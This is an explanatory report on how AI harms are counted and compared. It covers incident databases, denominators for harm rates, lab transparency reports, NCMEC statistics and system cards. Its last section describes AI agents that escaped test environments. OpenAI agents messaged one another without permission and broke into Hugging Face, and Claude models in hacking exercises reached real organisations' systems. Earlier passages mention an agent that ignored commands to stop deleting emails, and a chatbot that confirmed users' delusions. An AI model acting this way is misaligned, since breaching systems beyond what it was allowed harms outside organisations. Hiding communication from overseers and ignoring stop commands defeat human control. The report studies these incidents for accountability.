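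Richards and colleagues also suggest that companies respond more substantively when they harm an organisation than when they harm individual users. Microsoft wrote a blog post after the Tay incident but opened a formal inquiry within a month of an incident that harmed another organisation. The pattern is plausible, but the researchers call the evidence tentative, and two cases involving one company can't establish it.

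There are too few official responses for outsiders to use them to check most entries or rank companies by openness. The AI Incident Database's maintainers say that companies are in many ways best placed to catalogue AI incidents, but that doing so means documenting harms they could be sued for.

### What the databases do well

The AI Incident Database is much better at showing how AI systems fail than how often they fail. Even without a complete count of incidents, one report is enough to show that a type of failure can happen, and a second report about another company's product suggests that the cause may not be specific to one company.

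Trends in the types of harm are harder to establish but still useful. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts its monitor's entries into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and synthetic media, and tracks how each one's share of the coverage changes. A regulator could use this to decide what to investigate next, though a theme's share can fall without its incidents becoming less common.

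The entries are weaker on causes, because news reports rarely contain enough technical detail for a developer to avoid the same mistake. Richards and colleagues describe one exception, a study of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Its author could identify 24 sources of risk because official investigators had published so much about the case. For ordinary incidents, one scheme that researchers use to classify the database's entries labels each technical cause as known or possible, so that readers can tell evidence from expert guesswork.

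The database's recent entries on AI agents are useful even without that detail. Besides the two GPT-5.6 Sol cases, they include a deletion by Anthropic's Claude Code and an agent called OpenClaw that reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails despite commands to stop. Anyone giving an agent access to their files can learn from these cases to keep backups where the agent can't reach them, whichever company built it.

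## What should incidents be divided by when the product is a chatbot or an agent?

To turn database entries into rates, a researcher needs a measure of exposure, and chatbots and AI agents have no obvious one. Miles work fairly well for cars because every car does much the same thing, each mile brings some risk of a crash, and human drivers' exposure is measured in the same unit. A chatbot may help one person with a recipe and talk to the next about suicide. One conversation can be a single question, while another runs to hundreds of messages. Lin and colleagues argue that exposure is part of an evaluation's claim, not a correction to add afterwards. Choosing a denominator therefore means deciding what the rate will measure.

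### What each unit assumes

| Denominator | Assumption about harm | Who holds the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Each person faces a similar risk, however much they use the product | The developer, which may announce a total |
| Conversations | Each conversation carries a similar risk, however long it is | The developer |
| Tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) | Risk grows with the amount of text | Whoever runs the model |
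| Completed tasks | Each job carries a similar risk | The developer or deployer, if either counts them |
| Hours of autonomous work | Risk builds up while an agent acts alone | Whoever runs the agent |
| Opportunities for a specific harm | The harm can happen only in certain situations | Nobody, until someone classifies the conversations |

User counts are the easiest to find because companies often announce them. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. But figures for Google's Gemini are monthly, so someone who opens each app once a month is counted in every Gemini total and in only about one in four of ChatGPT's weekly totals.

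Dividing incidents by the number of conversations ignores how long each conversation is. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In one group of severe cases, Claude kept confirming users' beliefs that somebody was spying on them or persecuting them. These conversations ran to roughly 30 to 50 exchanges or more, and the users' claims grew more elaborate along the way. If harm builds up like this, one long conversation may be riskier than several short ones.

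Dividing by tokens accounts for the length of interactions but distorts the comparison in other ways. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can use orders of magnitude more tokens for a marginal gain in performance. A developer could halve its incidents per token without preventing any incidents if its model used twice as many tokens for the same work.

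For agents, attempted tasks would be a better unit than completed tasks, because an agent that deletes a production database has probably not completed its task. But tasks vary in size, from renaming a file to rebuilding a website. Hours of autonomous work are the closest equivalent to miles driven. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so a developer can evidently measure time. However, that figure includes time when a person is supervising, and the amount of activity in an hour varies, because a faster agent takes more actions and one user can run ten agents at once.

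The most precise denominator is the number of opportunities for a specific harm. For encouragement of suicide, this could be the number of conversations in which someone mentions suicidal thoughts, which excludes the millions of coding questions that could never have led to that harm. Mengesha and colleagues used this kind of denominator in their estimate for US chatbots. Its weakness is that a product can itself increase the number of opportunities. If a chatbot drew healthy people into delusions, their conversations would be counted in the denominator and hold down the chatbot's rate of harm per delusional conversation.

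### An example in which the ranking flips

Suppose that chatbots A and B have these invented records for the same year, and that every incident comes to light.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 10 million |
| Conversations | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Incidents | 50 | 20 |
| Incidents per million users | 0.5 | 2 |
| Incidents per billion conversations | 50 | 10 |

A is four times safer than B per user, but B is five times safer per conversation. The results differ because A's average user holds 10 conversations a year and B's holds 200. B's users face four times the risk that A's do, but they hold 20 times as many conversations. Chance does not plausibly explain either gap. If the two products were equally safe per user, we would expect B to have about six of the 70 incidents, and if they were equally safe per conversation, about 47.

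Someone who wants to know what happens to the people who take up a product, such as a health official or a parent, can use the rate per user. Using it this way assumes that new users will behave like existing ones. The rate per conversation is better suited to someone with a fixed amount of work to do. A company that expects a million customer enquiries next year will have about a million conversations whichever chatbot it buys, so it should prefer B if its enquiries resemble the conversations in B's record.

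The right unit also depends on how the harm arises. If an error in any conversation can cause the harm, as with wrong advice about a medicine, conversations are a sensible unit. Emotional dependence develops over many conversations, and heavy use may be part of the problem, so users are a better unit. If B's users talk to it 200 times a year because they have withdrawn from their friends, each extra conversation lowers B's rate per conversation and makes B look safer.

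### Adjusting for different users

Neither denominator makes the comparison fair if the two products serve different people, such as different age groups. Anthropic requires Claude.ai users to be at least 18, on the grounds that younger people are at greater risk of harm from chatbots. OpenAI admits teenagers and, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), moves users into a separate version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. Comparing overall rates of self-harm incidents would therefore mean comparing a service meant for adults with one that also serves teenagers.

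Incident rates also depend on what people use the product for. Sharma and colleagues measured "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential for a conversation to distort someone's beliefs or to hand their moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. They found a moderate or severe level in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software development. Suppose two chatbots each had rates of 8% and 1% on these topics. If four-fifths of the first one's conversations were about software and the rest about relationships, its overall rate would be 2.4%. If the second had the opposite mix, its overall rate would be 6.6%, almost three times as high, even though the two behave identically on each topic.

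The remedy is to calculate stratified rates, one for each group of users. An analyst can then compare adults with adults, or apply both developers' group rates to the same mix of users, much as Waymo reweights human crash rates to match where its cars drive. For some harms, it is worth separating users by profession, because a lawyer who cites an invented court case can face sanctions, while a curious reader may only be confused by it.

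Stratifying has drawbacks. B's 20 incidents, divided among five age groups, would average four per group, and chance could easily reorder rates based on so few. Some teenagers also give a false age, which can put them in the wrong group. Outsiders can't calculate the rates unless the developer publishes its usage for each group.

### Three denominators in a hospital

Santoro's Tech Policy Press article *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026) describes three possible denominators for AI that helps hospitals diagnose and treat patients. The first is the model inference, which is any output the software produces, whether or not anyone sees it. The second is the AI-assisted decision, in which the software makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The third is the patient encounter, which is any visit or stay in which an AI system was active.

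Suppose one patient stay in 1,000 results in harm, and each stay involves five AI-assisted decisions and 200 outputs. The harm rate is then one per 1,000 stays, one per 5,000 decisions or one per 200,000 outputs. If the vendor makes its software update each patient's risk score twice as often, the rate per output could halve without any change in care.

Santoro argues that each denominator implies a different theory of who is responsible, but doesn't explain the theories. Responsibility seems to fall on the model when the rate is per output, on the clinician and model together when it is per decision, and on the hospital that installed the system when it is per encounter. Encounters are the easiest to estimate from existing data, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that determined the treatment. Decisions are probably the best of the three, because they are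 where AI affects care. Most electronic health records don't flag them, though better logging could fix that.

Even a well-measured rate per decision would not show that the AI caused the harm, since sick patients often do badly anyway. Santoro says that showing cause would take a controlled comparison with care given without AI. Santoro also wants the rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway, because a good average can hide a high rate of harm in one group.

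Everyone agrees on the mile as the unit for driverless cars, but outsiders still lack most companies' mileage. The article is therefore too optimistic when it calls driverless cars the one field where this problem largely doesn't exist.

### Dividing an incident index by a usage index

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* tries to find AI's equivalent of deaths per vehicle mile for the industry as a whole. No single source counts all incidents or all use, so the paper combines several sources into an index of incidents and an index of use.

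Its incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI, lawsuits over such systems, and one series each from OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index averages ChatGPT's weekly users, Gemini's monthly users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens across providers, and business spending on access to AI models. Spending counts twice to balance the other four measures, which mostly reflect consumer use. The researchers divided each series by its 2023 value, where one existed, before averaging, so a value of 2 means the series has doubled.

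By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.196, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80% in two years. The paper takes this as a sign that frontier AI is becoming more reliable.

When the researchers left out one or two series at a time, the ratio still fell in 44 of 45 versions. It rose sharply in the version that excluded both the database entries and the lawsuits and kept only the companies' disclosures. The researchers attribute this rise partly to missing 2023 data.

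The size of the fall is much less certain. Database entries divided by business spending fell by 91% between 2023 and 2025, because spending grew 25-fold. The only comparison that takes both figures from one company divides OpenAI's moderation actions and reports by ChatGPT messages, and that ratio fell by 12.5% from 2024 to 2025. Averaging different kinds of usage lets the researchers avoid choosing one denominator, but it leaves unclear what a "unit of use" is.

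The paper acknowledges biases in its data. Press attention increases the database's count, while failures that have become routine may go unreported, and the researchers suspect that the second effect is much larger. The companies' disclosures are subject to surveillance bias. They also include harms that the companies prevented, which the paper says makes the estimated decline conservative. That is true only if prevented harms made up a growing share of the total. If their share stayed constant, the overcount would cancel out when each series is divided by its starting value.

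Growing underreporting would instead make the rate appear to fall more than it did. If the share of incidents that became public had halved since 2023, the true rate would have fallen by about 61% instead of 80%. The lawsuits are also awkward to divide by usage, because they include copyright disputes such as one the Toronto Star's publisher brought against OpenAI. A dispute over training data need not become more likely when people use the model more. With only three annual data points, the exercise reasonably supports the claim that usage has grown faster than visible incidents, but it doesn't show which developer is safer.

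### Estimating prevalence from sampled conversations

A developer can also measure problems without waiting for victims or journalists to report them. It can sample conversations, label each one using software called a classifier, and publish the share with a given feature. The denominator is the number of conversations sampled.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimates of this kind, published on October 27, 2025.

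| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users around then, so 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people a week. The categories overlap because one person can show several of these signs.

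These figures count people who may be in trouble, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. They are a denominator of the "opportunities" kind, and calculating a harm rate also requires the number of those conversations that ChatGPT handled badly. OpenAI says an update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, but it doesn't say how common they were in real use before the update. It does publish test scores, such as 91% compliance in conversations about suicide and self-harm. But it chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, so the remaining 9% is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

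Because these conversations are rare, small classifier errors can greatly distort the measured rate. Suppose 100 messages in every million show signs of psychosis. A classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest would flag 99 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, so the measured rate would be about eleven times the true rate. OpenAI makes the same general point, comparing the problem to testing for a rare disease.

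An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the formula recovers the correct figure of 100 per million, but it needs an extremely accurate estimate of the false-alarm rate. If the real rate were 0.09% instead of the assumed 0.1%, there would be about 100 fewer false alarms per million messages, and the formula would give roughly zero. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give its classifiers' error rates.

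### Why OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures can't be compared

The closest figures from another lab in 2026 come from Sharma and colleagues, two of whose four authors were Anthropic researchers. They sampled Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025, and found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of them. This measures something different from OpenAI's similar figure of 0.07% for psychosis or mania. OpenAI's figure describes the state of its users over a week, while Anthropic's describes what Claude did in a conversation, such as confirming a delusion or making up information.

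Sharma and colleagues also found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations, which is closer to what OpenAI measured. But this category covers people in any acute crisis, so it is broader than any of OpenAI's. The figure is also a share of conversations, while OpenAI reports shares of users and messages. Converting one into the other would require knowing how many conversations each person has and whether the conversations with signs of vulnerability come from a few people or many.

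The classifiers differ too. Sharma and colleagues had a Claude model rate each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That measure counts a "severe" rating as agreeing with a human's "moderate", but the 0.076% depends on telling the two apart. Anthropic uses a separate classifier to decide when to show Claude users a crisis helpline, and it also flags fiction about suicide. A rate based on that classifier could exceed OpenAI's only because more Claude users were writing such fiction.

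The definition alone can greatly change the result. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain and colleagues (2026) ran one classifier on 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. They found that 0.21% were about mental health when they required an identifiable person explicitly seeking help, and 4.90%, or 23 times as many, when they counted any mental health content. The larger figure may be inflated, because the classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of unrelated conversations in a check against human ratings. If that error rate held across the whole collection, false alarms alone could account for the 4.90%.

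A fair comparison would apply one definition and one classifier to similar samples from both companies. Outsiders can't arrange this because the conversations are private. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a partial solution. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic ran the analysis and gave the groups only aggregate results. The studies left out business accounts and customers who build their own products on Claude.

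The tool behind those studies was not designed to estimate how common harms are. In the appendix to the announcement, Anthropic warns that the tool's descriptions tend to overstate problems and that two runs on the same data will group conversations differently. It recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure prevalence.

Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has obtained anonymised data from both OpenAI and Anthropic. In August 2026 it released MHUsage, a dataset describing how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. Transluce used the companies' data to make its simulated users more realistic, not to rank the two products by harm to real users. But its work shows that two competitors can share sensitive usage data with the same outside organisation.

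A developer can't fully measure the use of an open-weight model, which it publishes for anyone to download and run. It can see conversations on its own website or app, but not those on other people's computers. Download counts don't help much, since one copy may sit unused while another serves a million people. For most of the model's use, the developer may not know the number of users, conversations or tokens, and it has no traffic to sample.

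## What do AI labs' own transparency reports reveal?

AI labs hold most of the usage data that outsiders lack, and the larger ones publish some of it regularly. They usually release each major model with a system card, which describes the safety tests they ran. Some also publish threat reports about people who tried to misuse their products. Transparency pages give running totals, such as how many accounts a company banned, how often governments asked for users' data, and how many reports the company sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC is the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and other sexual exploitation of children.

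OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and Anthropic's (2026) Transparency Hub give the fullest totals. Amazon publishes a yearly child-safety report, and Google reports on some of its services under EU law. xAI, Meta and TikTok gave figures to a US Senate inquiry, whose findings appear in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire* (2026). A dash in the table means the disclosure has no figure for the company's AI products.

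| Company | Disclosure and period | Accounts banned | Reports to NCMEC | Government requests for user data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Transparency page, January–June 2026 | – | 126,597 | 794 |
| Anthropic | Transparency Hub, January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 15,079 | In a separate report |
| xAI | Letter to the Senate, January 1–April 22, 2026 | – | Over 127,000 | – |
| Amazon | Child-safety report, 2025 | – | 4,376 confirmed, from AI training data | – |
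| Meta | Letter to the Senate, October–December 2025 | – | Over 2.6 million, from its social platforms | – |
| ByteDance (TikTok) | Letter to the Senate, January–June 2025 | – | Over 2.1 million, from its video app | – |
| Google | EU platform report, January–June 2025 | – | – | – |

The last three companies are large AI developers, but these figures mostly concern their older products. TikTok's count gives no information about the AI models made by ByteDance, a Chinese company. Google's EU report covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube but not its Gemini chatbot. Google publishes a count of its NCMEC reports elsewhere, but according to Maddy Varner's WIRED article *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), Google doesn't disclose what share of them involve AI.

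The number of government requests for user data mainly reflects how interested the police are in a company's users. OpenAI received 309 requests in the second half of 2025 and 794 in the next six months. The increase may mean that more people were planning crimes with ChatGPT, or that more detectives realised they could request chats. OpenAI handed over data in response to about two-thirds of the 309 requests. Figures for national security requests are even less precise. Anthropic reports only that it received between 0 and 99 in 2024.

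### What a ban count measures

Anthropic has published its bans, and what happened when users appealed, for four half-years.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
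| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the last of these periods, and the hub includes no explanation. Claude may have had many more users, or a larger share of them may have been abusing it. Anthropic may also have become better at detecting abuse, or stricter about what it tolerates. A single spammer who opens accounts in bulk could add thousands of bans.

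The grounds for a ban have also widened. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described the count as covering people who broke its Usage Policy, which sets out what Claude may be used for. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added its consumer terms, commercial terms and supported regions policy. The count could therefore include someone banned only for using Claude from a country Anthropic doesn't serve. This change came before the big jump, so it can't explain the jump unless Anthropic began enforcing the newer grounds more strictly in 2026.

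About 3.5% of bans led to an appeal in each of the last two periods, but Anthropic reversed 11% of the appealed bans in 2026, three times the earlier share. It may have been making more mistakes, or reviewing appeals more generously. We can't apply the 11% to all 11.4 million bans, because people who did nothing wrong are probably more likely to appeal.

Even if every ban were correct, the number of bans would not measure harm. Banning a fraudster adds one to the total whether the fraudster has yet to contact a victim or has already defrauded a hundred people.

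Reports to NCMEC show more clearly how rules and detection can change a count. A 2024 law, the REPORT Act, required online companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement as well as CSAM. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records a 323% rise in trafficking reports in 2025 and attributes it at least partly to the law. Reports of sadistic groups that push children to harm themselves rose by more than 125%, which NCMEC attributes largely to better reporting by companies.

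Improved detection explains less of Anthropic's own increase. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half, then made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. In the first period it relied on hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those of known abuse images. It later added classifiers that can recognise new images. But 12,614 of the 2026 reports came from hash matching, so the classifiers account for only a small part of the rise. Growth in use, longer hash lists or wider scanning could account for the rest. Anthropic also switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports, and its three categories for 2026 add up to 254 fewer than the total.

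### Amazon's million false alarms

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related CSAM in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The article ran under a headline that AI-generated images of child abuse were flooding the internet, and a press release for a Senate bill cited it. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (2026) describes how this misunderstanding lasted six months.

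A Bloomberg investigation revealed in January 2026 that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. Amazon had been scanning material from the public web before training its models on it, and had reported whatever seemed to match a known abuse image. Amazon (2026) told the Senate in a letter that it had made 1,098,047 such reports in 2025. After its staff reviewed them, it confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671 (99.6%) as false positives.

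The error came from the matching threshold. Image-matching software can accept near matches so that it also catches cropped or resized copies. A looser threshold catches more of these copies but also flags more innocent pictures. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold. That makes sense for cleaning training data, since losing a million harmless pictures does a model little harm, but much less sense for reports that another organisation has to process.

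Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If that means at least two billion, the software wrongly flagged fewer than one harmless item in 1,800. But real abuse images were so rare that there were still 250 false alarms for each one.

Police could do little with the genuine finds at first. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), none of the 1.1 million reports was actionable, because they contained no location or suspect. Pfefferkorn adds that they didn't include the file or its hash. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* (2026), Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would not be actionable. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn it learned about the false positives only in January 2026. Amazon has since given NCMEC the web addresses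 of the confirmed images, where it had them.

NCMEC's published total for 2025 is 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI, and the total still includes Amazon's reports. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page breaks it down.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | Over 12,000 |
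| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading a file and writing a prompt | Over 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, with no prompt in the report | Over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell how AI was involved | Over 133,000 |

Without Amazon's retracted reports, the total would be about 400,000, and AI-linked reports would have grown about sixfold from 2024 instead of more than twentyfold. The 2024 figure may have a similar flaw, since Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year. A sixfold rise is still alarming, and NCMEC has identified more than 275 real victims of AI-generated CSAM. However, the original total of 1.5 million was a very poor measure of the number of AI-generated images.

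Amazon now has people check the matches before it reports them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Its 2026 count should therefore fall steeply even if the amount of abuse material on the web stays the same.

### Why the largest reporter need not be the worst offender

Before the correction, Amazon appeared to have about 200 times as many cases as Anthropic in 2025. Afterwards it had fewer, with 4,376 confirmed images to Anthropic's 5,618 reported pieces of content. Amazon's images came from other people's websites, and Anthropic scans for material that users upload, so neither number measures what the company's models produced. Amazon says it knows of no case in which its models generated CSAM, so anyone who avoided its AI products because of the headline count was misled.

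US law requires companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material that they become aware of, but using NCMEC's hash list to look for it is voluntary. By the end of 2025, 78 companies had access to the list. More than 2,000 were registered to make reports, and just over 300 sent any that year. A company that doesn't look for the material can comply with the law and have a very low count. Carmakers that don't monitor their cars for crashes can have low counts for the same reason, and hospital data show the same surveillance bias.

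The number of reports also depends on how a company splits or combines them. OpenAI says it may file several reports about the same user or image, and its total includes supplements to earlier reports. Discord, a chat platform, told the Senate that it would combine reports into 12-hour batches to reduce duplicates, which will lower its count without making children safer.

xAI's figures deserve a closer look. In its letter, Fernández (2026) says the company made over 135,000 reports in 2025 and over 127,000 more by April 22, 2026. That is about 1,100 a day in 2026, against roughly 700 a day for OpenAI, although ChatGPT almost certainly has far more users than xAI's chatbot, Grok. Abuse per user may therefore be more common on Grok. But xAI may also scan more of what its users do, or file more reports on each of them. By January 2026 it had resubmitted its earlier reports with fuller details,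 for 28,255 users. If those users account for all the 2025 reports, each was the subject of nearly five.

Outside estimates of the images made with Grok are better evidence against it than its NCMEC count. In a letter to X, the social network that carries the chatbot, Senator Ossoff (2026) cites reports that people used Grok to post at least 23,000 sexualised images of children in nine days in December 2025, along with 1.8 million of women. Many of these images may not meet the legal definition of CSAM, but the estimates cover what Grok made and people published, which is a much closer measure of harm than the number of reports its maker filed.

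The quality of the reports is easier to compare than their number, because it can be expressed as a share of each company's own reports. NCMEC names twelve companies that each sent at least 100 reports in 2025 and, in more than half of them, gave too little information to work out where the offence took place. The list includes xAI, Amazon's AI division and Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Report quality is some indication of how carefully a company reports, but a company could file excellent reports about a dangerous product. Quality can also change quickly. More than 90% of xAI's reports were originally unusable, but NCMEC says they have since improved.

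### Shared forms with different contents

A standard form does not by itself make companies' reports consistent. The form they already use to report to NCMEC has one checkbox for generative AI. Under NCMEC's instructions, a ticked box means that a file is believed to be AI-generated, but Pfefferkorn and her colleagues found in interviews that companies tick it for several reasons, including known abuse images in training data and text prompts that ask for new ones.

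Companies also fail to tick the box when they should. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in the reports, while the companies had flagged just over 11,000. Counts based on the box therefore greatly overstated AI-generated material at Amazon and omitted most of it elsewhere.

Pfefferkorn asked NCMEC to replace the box with more specific options. NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of modernising the system, but that companies would still decide how much information to give it. In June 2026, Ossoff (2026) asked NCMEC to define a "generative AI nexus" and to count chatbot conversations separately from AI-generated images.

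The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, comes closest to giving the labs a common statutory format for reporting on their wider activities. It requires companies to publish how they moderate content, using standard spreadsheets. OpenAI and Anthropic both filled these in for 2025, but for different periods and services. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers the whole year and includes ChatGPT, its search feature, the custom chatbots that users build, a video generator and a developer forum. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) starts in May and covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the law. Anthropic says the format doesn't always suit a service like Claude.

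Two companies can also count differently under the same heading. OpenAI counts a warning to a user as a suspension of service, and if it removes a piece of content and closes the account, it counts each action separately. A company that recorded only actual suspensions would look far more lenient, or as if it had far less abuse. OpenAI cautions that the data may not be comparable across services or periods.

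Unlike US law, the EU law produces a count of users. ChatGPT's search feature had about 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025, according to The News' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026). An analyst can't simply divide OpenAI's moderation figures by this user count, because those figures also cover the rest of ChatGPT and several other products. The user count is well above the 45 million at which the European Commission can designate a service as very large and subject it to stricter rules. In April 2026, the Commission was considering whether to do so. Google already has to report twice a year on its designated services.

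*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes another way to create a common format, in which insurers would pool their policyholders' incidents in a shared database and classify them by a common standard. Insurers have leverage that NCMEC lacks because they can require details as a condition of cover.

### Who chooses the cases in a threat report?

Labs say they publish threat reports mainly to help other defenders. A hacker banned by Anthropic can move to a competitor's model, but if Anthropic also publishes how the hacker worked, the competitor can look for the same pattern and the likely victims can fix the weakness. Anthropic's reports include one on what it called the first reported cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. One well-described case is enough to help defenders, whether or not it is typical.

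AI labs choose which cases to publish in their transparency reports, and they can only publish cases they caught. This matters to anyone using the reports to judge a lab, because a lab with poor detection would have little to report, and a lab that found something embarrassing could leave it out. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children made a similar complaint to the Senate about the companies that report to it, saying that many "regularly tout the number of reports they submit" without disclosing that millions of those reports lack basic information.

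The problem remains when reports include numbers. In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of cyber misuse by 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that 67% had used AI to help write malware, and that the share of actors posing at least a medium risk had risen from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. But Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 alone, so the 832 are fewer than one in 1,700 of its bans. Attackers may have become more dangerous, or Anthropic's investigators may have become better at finding the dangerous ones. The percentages describe only the cases Anthropic studied, so they don't show how often people misuse Claude or whether they misuse it more than ChatGPT.

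### Why system cards resist comparison

System cards should avoid these problems, since a lab can run as many tests as it likes without waiting for anyone to misuse the product. But their results still can't be compared across labs, because each lab largely designs its own tests. One lab may ask directly for bomb-making instructions, while another uses disguised requests that fooled its previous model. If both report a 99% refusal rate for a new model, the second result is much more impressive. OpenAI's test on suicide and self-harm is of this harder kind, since it uses deliberately difficult conversations.

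Test settings also affect the failure rates that labs report. If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain kind of request 2% of the time, a lab that tries each request once will report a failure rate of about 2%. A lab that tries each request ten times and counts a failure if any answer is harmful will report about 18%, assuming the attempts are independent. Labs may also let a model reason for longer or give it tools, and they may test it with or without the safeguards used in the product. Anthropic runs separate classifiers alongside Claude to catch violations as they happen, so a test of Claude alone could make the product look more dangerous than it is.

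Someone then has to decide which answers were harmful. Most labs have another AI model do much of this grading, using instructions the labs write themselves. If ten out of a hundred answers roughly outline how to commit a crime but give no usable detail, a lenient grader will count no failures and a strict one will count 10%.

A lab could at least show whether its own models are improving by running the same test, with the same settings and grader, on each new one. But once a model scores nearly 100%, the test can no longer measure progress, and the lab has good reason to replace it with a harder one. The score may then drop even if the new model is safer, so to keep scores comparable, the lab would also have to run the harder test on its old models.

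## How should a developer's silence be read?

An AI lab that reports no incidents may have had none, may not have looked for any, or may be keeping quiet about them. Outsiders rarely learn which, but in 2026 they did for several labs, after AI agents in training or security tests got into other organisations' computer systems.

### What OpenAI disclosed

The first public report came from the victim, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, it announced in *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. It did not know whose model was responsible.

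Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own. It had been testing how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off, and the models had got out of the test environment to look for the answers. On August 26, OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which gives the order of events.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
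| May 12 | An agent in training leaves a first message for other agents, which it was not supposed to contact |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI's security team responds to an outage the agents caused, but its leaders don't know about the messages |
| July 10–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
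| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it makes the connection to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI went public one day after it made the connection, but about eight weeks after its staff saw the first warning signs. The quick disclosure is evidence of candour, but the eight-week delay is evidence about how well the company detects problems and passes warnings on. We know about that delay only because OpenAI disclosed it.

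On July 28 OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. It says the events did not affect its customers' data. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour and took no payment. Their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation, so outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's account of what it knew and when.

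### What Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the search on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day. It contacted the affected organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30.

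In each case, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercise. One model got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. Another put malicious software online that ran on 15 outside systems, and then got into a security company's infrastructure. The third broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

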